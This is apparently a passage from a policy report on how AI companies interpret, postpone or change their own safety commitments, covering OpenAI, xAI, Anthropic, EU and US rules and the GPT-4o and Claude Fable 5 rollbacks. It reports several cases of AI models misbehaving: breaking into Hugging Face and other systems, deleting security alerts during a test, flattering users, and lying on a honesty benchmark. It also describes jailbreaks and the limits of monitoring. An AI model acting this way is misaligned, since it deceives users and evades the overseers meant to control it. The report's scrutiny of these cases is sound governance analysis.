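| Where does autonomy come in? | In the description of the risk, next to the list of safeguards | As a condition for the safeguards |
| What if the model lacks autonomy? | OpenAI can argue this in a report on its safeguards | OpenAI does not need the safeguards |
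| What protection is there? | Enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Monitoring that is not "adequate for a Safeguards Report" |

*Long-range autonomy* is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyber-attack, without human direction. The monitoring was asynchronous, meaning it reviewed the model's work afterwards, so it could reveal a pattern of bad behaviour but could not block a harmful action. OpenAI had been running it for five months and took the results as a sign that the model had little tendency to misbehave. It acknowledged that this was weaker than the protection a safeguards report would need.

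### Whether the wording was ambiguous

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's new law, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the group had misread it. OpenAI had already explained its intended meaning in a note in the system card and promised to clarify the wording in a future version of the framework.

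OpenAI's best argument is that the rule is meant to stop a model from getting past its sandboxes (closed test environments) and monitoring, and then undermining the company's control of every other risk. The framework says this could happen "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A model that cannot work alone for long is unlikely to manage it, so strict safeguards would have little to prevent.

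The framework's wording supports the critics' reading. Its list of safeguards contains no condition about autonomy. It lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one of the claims OpenAI can make in a safeguards report about a misaligned model. Showing a lack of autonomy is therefore a way to satisfy the requirement, and the Safety Advisory Group would assess that claim along with the evidence and the remaining risk. For models that are High in any category, a separate table calls for a misalignment report in connection with long-range autonomy. If the cybersecurity rule applied only to autonomous models, it would add little to that table.

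Most outside readers agreed with the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion. These readers already knew about the dispute, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, predates it. It also read a High cyber label as requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, but added "probably". OpenAI's wording may therefore not have been perfectly clear, though the company's own reading was not the natural one.

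### Whether the model lacked autonomy

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company needed good evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could not work alone for long. A spokesperson told Nolan that substitute tests and expert judgement, including that of the Safety Advisory Group, supported that conclusion. But OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test or firm threshold for long-range autonomy.

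Some results in the same card suggest the opposite. OpenAI wrote that the network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one exercise, the model set off security alerts, found a key in a log file, and used it to delete the alerts before finishing the task. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that it was still making progress on difficult hacking problems after tens of hours. Apollo Research scored its ability to sabotage AI research at 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2, and warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based on what a model cannot do.

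None of this proves that the model could have escaped OpenAI's control. The testers had told it to attack or sabotage something, and Apollo found that it rarely deceived people on its own initiative. It also failed every task in a demanding outside test of multi-stage attacks. The evidence on autonomy was mixed, as it had been on hacking ability. But OpenAI had applied the hacking safeguards because it could not rule out dangerous skills, whereas it treated the model as lacking autonomy even though it could not measure autonomy properly.

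OpenAI had two better options. It could have written a misalignment safeguards report that made its case about autonomy and listed the weaknesses in the evidence. Or it could have declared an exception, with the existing monitoring as a compensating control and a date for stronger controls. Either would have taken more work than a note about wording and might have delayed the release.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no authority is publicly known to have acted over the release. The dispute resumed in July, when Calvin and Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that models OpenAI was using internally seemed to have reached the *Critical* threshold for cyber-attacks. They again based their case against OpenAI on its own definitions, and nobody outside the company could settle whether they were right.

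### xAI's limit on lying

xAI had a rule that was much harder to call ambiguous. In August 2025 it published its first full safety framework, after a draft in February that had consisted largely of placeholders. The new version barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model says under pressure with what it otherwise says it believes.

About a week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 per cent of the time. According to Gallagher, who wrote about the case for the Midas Project, xAI justified the release by saying the threshold did not apply because it had designed the model for coding.

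A company might reasonably set different honesty limits for a coding tool and a general chatbot. Programmers mostly want working code, and a model's willingness to lie in conversations about other subjects may be a poor guide to how well it writes software.

Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts for its user than when it only talks. A coding agent can change files and run commands, and its user often relies on its account of what it did. For example, if it falsely reports that a program passed its tests, the user may install a program that does not work. The MASK score does not measure how often the model would make such false reports, but it gave xAI a reason to find out before release.

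The timing also counts against xAI. The two publications were only a week apart, so the company was probably already preparing the coding model when it issued the rule. xAI could have stated in the rule that the limit covered only general-purpose models. Readers could then have criticised the exclusion before the release, and xAI would have had to defend it without a finished product ready to launch.

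A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, one percentage point below the limit. (Gallagher calls this figure the model's "honesty rate" but also describes it as just below the threshold, so it must be the rate of lying.) On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone could move a score near 50 per cent by about three points in either direction. The result therefore satisfies the rule but gives little confidence that the model lies less than half the time.

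### Work promised for later

A postponed safeguard is easier to judge, because outsiders can check whether the company delivered it. In its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3", including the capabilities that would count as ASL-4 and the tests that would warn of them. This was meant to stop the company from reaching one level of danger without knowing what to look for at the next.

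Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. By then its policy contained the capability thresholds it had promised for the next level, but not the detailed warning tests it had also promised.

When a journalist asked about this, Anthropic called the 2023 text "outdated". In October 2024 it had redefined the levels as sets of safeguards and dropped the requirement to define each level in advance. Anthropic also denied that it could change its policy whenever it liked. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a separate oversight trust. Anthropic's main list of past versions omitted the promise's removal, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page showed it.

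Anthropic did not break the policy in force on the release date. It had changed the text seven months before the promise was due. The missing tests still mattered, because one of the tests Anthropic used to rule out ASL-4 had no clear pass mark. Setting pass marks earlier would have made it harder to interpret a doubtful result in the model's favour.

Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards only as a precaution, so one could also argue that it never "reached" ASL-3 and did not yet have to provide the promised definition. But under that reading, a company could remain unsure indefinitely whether it had reached the level, and never have to provide the definition.

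Anthropic left much less time when it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude more insiders, making the change only eight days before the release. The security controls were in place on 22 May, but outsiders cannot tell whether they would have met the earlier version. Both Anthropic and JPMorgan, with its new risk model, changed a standard just as the old one was about to constrain them. Unlike JPMorgan's traders, Anthropic published the change before relying on it.

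OpenAI also postponed some safeguard work on GPT-5.3-Codex. Testers it hired to attack one of the model's misuse filters found six complete universal jailbreaks, and the UK AI Security Institute found another in about 10 hours. OpenAI decided the jailbreaks did not justify delaying the release, because attackers would still face other safeguards. It said it would fix the six its testers had found, but gave no date.

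In February OpenAI promised to clarify one sentence of the framework, but the clearer wording was slow to appear and became part of a much larger revision. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI was still applying the framework and linking to its April 2025 update. Four weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was "working on a framework" for the separate question of when training may continue.

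Stronger internal monitoring came only after an accident. In July, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a popular repository for AI software. They took more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

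OpenAI then required closer monitoring when it trains its most capable models, which takes roughly 20 per cent more computing. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company halts the process, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The February monitoring could not intervene in this way. By 18 November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

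The models in the July incident were newer and stronger than GPT-5.3-Codex, and the safeguards missing in February might not have stopped them. But OpenAI had gone without protection because it underestimated a model's capabilities, which was the kind of mistake its critics had worried about.

### Why an interpretation leaves no record

The way a company avoids a requirement affects what anyone can check afterwards.

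| Move | Does the company accept that the rule applies? | What others can check later |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a safeguard | Yes | Whether the substitute is as good |
| Postponing it | Yes | Whether the company finished the work, and when |
| Changing the rule | Yes, until the change | The old and new texts, if both are public |
| Interpreting the rule | No | Nothing, unless the company explains its reading |

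On OpenAI's reading, GPT-5.3-Codex was not missing any required misalignment safeguards, so there was no exception that could expire or need renewal when the next model came out. If OpenAI had accepted that the safeguards were required and had kept an exception register like a bank's, the entry would have named the missing protection, the person who approved going without it, and the date by which staff had to supply it.

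An *exception by interpretation* can therefore last longer than an open exception, even if both leave out the same safeguard. The framework's checks also don't cover it. OpenAI promises to investigate reported violations, but a release that fits the company's reading of the framework is not a violation. OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge lowering its safeguards in response to a competitor, but it has no similar duty under the framework when it decides that a safeguard was never required.

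Companies have to interpret their rules, and recording every small decision would make the important ones hard to find. It would be enough to record cases where a literal reading would require a safeguard and the company adopts a reading that does not. Before release, the company could publish both readings, its reasons, the name of whoever decided and the date. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that when a framework is revised without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weaker commitment.

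The public knows about these two interpretations only because OpenAI published its note about the wording and xAI disclosed a score that could be compared with its limit. A company that disclosed neither would have been harder to accuse, so penalizing the interpretation alone could lead companies to publish less. Requiring companies to record their interpretations in advance would apply equally to those that now disclose nothing.

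## Delays and conditions written into law in Europe and the United States

OpenAI and xAI could each decide what their own rules meant. Laws in Europe and some American states now limit that freedom. The European rules also include a delay much like a bank's temporary exception. The delay has a deadline and is available only to companies that a regulator trusts.

### The 15-day delay in the European Code

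The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning risks of large-scale harm. A voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, explains in more detail how to do this, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in another way and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, may receive more requests for information.

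The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a company to give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, by the day it releases a model. Measure 7.7 allows the report to be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report "without delay".

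The interim report has two parts. Under Measure 7.2, the company must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it allowed. It must also say what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification, how it decided to go ahead, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. Under Measure 7.5, it must report anything about the model that materially changes the risks from AI more widely, such as a cheaper way to train powerful models or written reasoning by the model that people find harder to follow.

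The company can send everything else up to three weeks later, including the results of the safety tests, at least five random samples of the model's answers from each relevant test, the description of the safeguards and any reports by outside testers. Until then, the AI Office may have the company's conclusion without most of the evidence for it.

| What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
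| Approve its safety framework | Two weeks before release |
| Complete the full risk assessment | Before release |
| Find the risks acceptable | Before release |
| Deliver the Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| Publish a summary, if needed to assess or reduce the risks | None given |

A company may therefore delay its full report but not its risk assessment. A company that sent an interim report while its biology tests were still running would break the Code, because it would have to justify a risk it had not finished assessing. The Code is less clear about whether the full report must exist on release day. One passage commits companies to creating it before release, which would mean they could delay only sending it. But a company with a finished report would have little reason to hold it back, so the delay probably exists to give staff time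 to write it.

The Code's rule on delays is stricter than the 2026 American banking guidance, which sets no deadline for finishing a validation. But the Code does not define good faith for this purpose or limit how often a company may use the delay, so a company could in principle use it for every release. The same rule also applies to open-weight models, which a company cannot withdraw once they are released. If the AI Office found a serious mistake in the full report on an open-weight model, people might already have been downloading the model for three weeks.

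The 15-business-day delay allowed in Europe would have been too short to cover Google's delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Counted from the model's release, it would have ended on 15 April 2025, at least 13 days before Google published the dangerous-capability results. However, a company can meet the European deadline and still inform the public later, because the Model Report goes to the AI Office and the public summary has no deadline.

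There is no public record of a company using the delay. There may never be one, because both reports can stay confidential and the Code does not require anyone to announce that a report was late.

### Changes to a model already on sale

A company must update its Model Report if something materially undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Changes that could do this include the examples in Measure 7.6, such as further training, new tools and more computing per answer. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must complete a new risk assessment and the updated report before the change reaches customers. It then has five business days to deliver the update, or longer if it qualifies for the same 15-day delay.

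When the cause of an update is outside the company's control, such as an accident or a better testing method, the company only has to finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time", since it can hardly assess unexpected changes in advance. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

These rules would have been useful in the dispute over Deep Think, since Google has signed the Code. The Code lets companies reuse earlier work only if it is still appropriate, so Google would have had to determine that the older tests still suited the upgraded system. Whether it did so is a matter between Google and the AI Office.

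The Code also treats at least 20 business days of testing as a rough standard for most risks and methods, and the same standard applies to the time outside evaluators should get. By comparison, METR had 15 days to test o3 and o4-mini together. If a company searches early but cannot find a qualified outside evaluator, it may go ahead without one, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

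### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Companies release many small or cheap models that are weaker than ones they have already assessed. For these, the Code has a shortcut. The company picks a *safe reference model* and shows that the new model is "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk. It must meet three conditions:

1. The new model creates no materially different way for the harm to happen.
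2. It scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant quick test, apart from small increases that do not materially raise the risk.
3. The company knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially raise the risk.

If a model qualifies for a particular risk, the company does not need outside evaluators to test it for that risk and does not have to give independent researchers free access to study it after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates. The company must still report to the AI Office and justify the comparison in that report.

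The second condition is stricter than OpenAI's reason for publishing no safety report on GPT-4.1. Under the Code, a new model fails this condition if it is ahead on even one relevant test, such as a test of hacking skill, even if it is far behind on the others. A Pro version that outscored the ordinary model on biology tests would fail, unless the increase was too small to affect the risk.

The rules for choosing a reference model are weaker. It can be a model that has been through the full assessment, but it can also be any model released before the Code was published, provided the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report one day before the Code was published. If the model was on sale in the EU that day, it could serve as a reference without having passed the Code's assessment.

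A reference model can also lose its status, for example if researchers discover a danger in it. The company then has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. Customers can keep using the dependent model during that time, so this is a conditional approval with a deadline. Six months is a long time for a model that has just lost its main evidence of safety.

### Enforcement since August 2026

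The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them at first. According to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, enforcement began one year after that date for new models and will begin two years after it for models that were already on the market. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 were already on the market, so the Office cannot enforce the rules against them until August 2027.

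Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the AI Office can demand documents, test models itself, and order a company to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before giving such an order, it normally holds talks in which the company can offer commitments, and the Commission can make these binding. Binding commitments of this kind would be a conditional approval imposed after release. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

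The Office has few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can also learn about violations from people who work with AI developers, through a secure reporting channel announced in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

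So far, the Office has mostly asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most capable models. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the questions cover protection against theft of a model, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. Some developers did not receive the safety questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them. These subjects are central to the Model Report, so the answers could show whether companies' reports are adequate.

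The first disputes about particular incidents concern AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems. The Office questioned OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations. It had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report about another incident, known as RubyGems. The Act requires reports of "serious" incidents but does not make clear how serious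 they must be.

The Commission's questions to the two companies were still in the news on 24 November, when *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) led with them. None of these accounts mentions a fine, a withdrawal order or a case about a late Model Report. A Commission spokesman said in September that the Act was "fully enforced", but nobody outside the Office can yet tell how strictly it treats a report that is late or lacks detail.

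### California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025) requires less information than the EU Code, but the information must be public. The law has been in force since January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or "substantially modified" model. A system card counts as this report if it includes the required information.

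Every developer covered by the law must give basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its safety framework. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyber-attacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

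California's law has no grace period, so a large developer that published its first model card weeks after release, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now break the law. Calling the model experimental would not help, because "deploy" means making it available to others, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The European delay is therefore less useful to a company that launches in California and Europe on the same day. It must already have a public summary of its results, so the extra three weeks mostly help with the detailed evidence.

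SB 53 requires a company to write a framework, publish it and follow it, but does not require it to finish any particular test. Skipping a biology test is a violation if the framework requires that test before release, but if the framework leaves the timing open, the company could apparently publish a truthful report that lists the test as unfinished. The company also decides in its framework what counts as a substantial modification. It could therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less, although the framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy.

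A company can also change the framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. A company that relaxed a security standard eight days before a release, as Anthropic did before Claude Opus 4, could publish the change as late as 22 days after the release.

The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt, but the duty to follow the framework has no such exemption. If a court rejected OpenAI's reading of its own rules for GPT-5.3-Codex, the exemption might cover the company's public statements but not the missing safeguards.

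The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. That is a small amount for a company that earns billions and wants to release a model a month earlier, so the law depends more on embarrassment and on insiders who report violations. It protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, and they are the most likely to know that a test was unfinished. No penalty under the law is publicly known.

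### New York and Illinois

Two similar state laws take effect at the start of 2027. The details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and, for the Illinois audits, from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Law | In force | Main deadline | Annual independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Serious safety incidents reported within 15 days | No |
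| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Serious safety incidents reported within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | First audits due from 2028 | Yes |

New York's law covers developers above the same revenue threshold as California's and also requires them to publish safety frameworks. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. The reporting period is shorter than California's, which matters most after release, when a fault that testing missed has already caused harm.

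The Illinois audit could do more to detect unfinished reviews, because an auditor with access to internal records could compare the date of each test with the release date. Outsiders could not do this for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But an annual audit may come many months after a release, and by then the company may have replaced the model.

### Release on the US government's terms

The US federal government has influenced releases without a law that requires its approval. In June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. The full 30 days would include about 20 business days, the testing period that the European Code considers appropriate.

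Even so, OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. This resembled a conditional approval, with limited access as the compensating control. Because the condition came from outside the company, OpenAI could not relax it without going against the government's wishes, which removes one weakness of the exceptions that companies grant themselves.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. The argument is strong because the Commerce Department could apply pressure in other ways. In June, it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, and a company that knows this can happen may not feel free to refuse a request.

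A formal licence would at least have published criteria and a way to appeal. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell which tests a model must pass, who decides that a limited release can become general, or whether the government treats competing companies alike.

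## GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5: what withdrawal and later review can achieve

A company that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it after release, so a review that finishes late may still prevent some harm. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced a faulty version of GPT-4o within five days. In June 2026, the US government's actions led Anthropic to take two models offline for almost three weeks.

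### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. An update that OpenAI began to release on 24 April made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it tried to please people at the expense of honest advice. According to VentureBeat (2025), users reported that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and that such behaviour raises concerns about mental health.

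| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | Released the update in ChatGPT |
| 26–27 April | Monitored early use and feedback |
| 27 April, late at night | Changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects |
| 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| 29 April | Published a short explanation |
| 2 May | Published a fuller account and promised changes to its reviews |

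OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had also changed the model's use of memory and more recent data. Each change looked useful by itself, but the company's early conclusion was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

The GPT-4o update had passed its review. Automated tests of its behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model and judge its manner, thought it felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers had discussed that risk for some time, but the release process included no test for it. The company relied on the good scores despite the testers' unease, and later described this decision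 as "the wrong call".

The GPT-4o case showed a gap in the rules, not a release exception. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used its tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress. Another month of the same tests would probably not have revealed the fault. Trial users' approval was also a poor guide, because flattery is pleasant at first. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's earlier explanation, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

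OpenAI found the problem quickly because ordinary users could see it in a single conversation and complain. Few faults are so visible. If a model occasionally helped someone build a weapon, that person would have no reason to report it, and OpenAI might not discover it during a weekend of monitoring.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability and personality, even if trial results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgement. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates, with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Willison (2025), a software developer who had called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin", compared the second to a good engineering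 report on a service failure.

Under the new rules, the testers' unease could have stopped the April release. OpenAI still decides how much unease is enough to stop a release, and it will often face that decision because a new version can feel odd to an expert without being harmful.

### The order against Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Like the later 5.1 pair, they were the same model with stricter safeguards on Fable, and only selected organisations could use Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. Before release, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

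Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, ten days after the executive order on early government access to new models. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The rule covered its own foreign employees, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

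Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for everyone, including Americans. It described Fable as a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The stated reason was national security. Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary, but officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that researchers at Amazon had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) says that Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the government.

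Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. In its own tests, many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion, but other researchers could repeat such tests. If the result is right, the order took little away from attackers, who could use another model.

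Outside opinion was divided. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who called the order "simply cartoonish" and could not tell whether it was aimed at Anthropic in particular. The company was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, replied that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it. S&P Global (2026) reports that an official later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to.

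The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had long held that using software remotely does not count as exporting it. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

### What changed before the models returned

On 26 June the department allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day.

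In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8 instead. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming, which inconvenienced customers. Anthropic reported that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

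The return was a conditional approval. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The reported conditions have no expiry date, and the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic did not keep its promises or if circumstances changed.

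Anthropic could have added the classifier without first taking the model away from everyone. The shutdown pressured the company to act quickly and gave the government time to examine the evidence. But Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such volatile policy undermines safety and governance worldwide. It could also discourage companies from telling officials about the weaknesses they find, because even a narrow weakness could lead to every customer losing access to a model.

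Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies have since begun drafting a common scale for judging jailbreaks. It would measure how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack would still take, and how easily others could find the method. Anthropic's evidence suggests that the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. A government could use the same scale to decide in advance which findings justify a shutdown, much as a bank can decide in advance which results would require it to stop using a model.

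### What a rollback needs

A rollback requires a safe earlier version. OpenAI had one, because the previous GPT-4o had not flattered people to the same degree. The case was less clear for Fable because, by Anthropic's account, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, so moving customers to it did not remove the ability that had worried the government. A rollback also requires the company to keep the earlier version ready to run. OpenAI's full rollback took about 24 hours, partly because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

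The developer also needs *control of every copy*. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models' weights on servers they control or rent, and customers send requests over the internet, so the company can cut off everyone at once by blocking those requests. But a shutdown cannot recover what people have already obtained, so someone who used Fable to write attack code on 10 June still had that code on 13 June.

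Finally, it needs *customers who can switch*. OpenAI learned how hard switching can be when it released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users objected strongly, and by Sunday the chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring the old model back, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reports that he announced its return on Tuesday 12 August. Altman said that it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models people relied on for their work, and that some users were more attached to particular models than people had been to earlier kinds of technology.

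OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying subscribers had needed more time to move their work and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after giving its newer models more adjustable personalities. By then only 0.1 per cent of users chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI still let business and education customers keep it in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

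OpenAI had removed GPT-4o in August to simplify its product, not because the model was dangerous, and the company might have resisted the complaints if safety had been at stake. The episode is still a warning, because people may be most attached to a model whose fault they enjoy. Users had disliked GPT-4o's exaggerated friendliness in April, but a milder form might have won more defenders than critics. A gradual retirement over six months suits an outdated product but would be little use for a model that was harming people.

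### Why nobody can recall open weights

The developer of an open-weight model gives up control of the copies at release. Anyone who downloads the files can run them on their own computers without contacting the developer, and can pass them on. They can also leave out the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

If the developer later finds a serious flaw, it can delete the official download, publish a corrected version and ask hosting companies to switch. Careful users will probably cooperate, but attackers have no reason to and may prefer the flawed version.

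Reddie notes that American export restrictions had so far not covered open-weight models because nobody can practically contain their spread after publication. The government can therefore act most forcefully against hosted models, which are also the ones developers can most easily correct. For open-weight models, nearly all the protection has to come before release.

### A calculation of what late review is worth

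The value of a late review depends on four things, which can be multiplied together:

**Value of late review = chance of a serious flaw × chance of finding it × share of later harm that withdrawal stops × harm still to come**

In this invented example, a model has a 5 per cent chance of a serious flaw, which would cause 100 units of harm over the model's time in use if nobody acted. A review has a 60 per cent chance of finding the flaw, and withdrawing the model prevents 90 per cent of the remaining harm. If the review finishes when 75 of the 100 units are still to come, review and withdrawal together avoid an expected 2.0 units of harm (0.05 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 75).

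The same review before release would avoid 3.0 units, since the company could correct the flaw before anyone used the model.

| When the review finishes | Share of later harm stopped | Harm still to come | Expected harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 100% | 100 | 3.0 |
| After release, hosted model | 90% | 75 | 2.0 |
| Much later, hosted model | 90% | 20 | 0.5 |
| After release, open weights | 5% | 75 | 0.1 |

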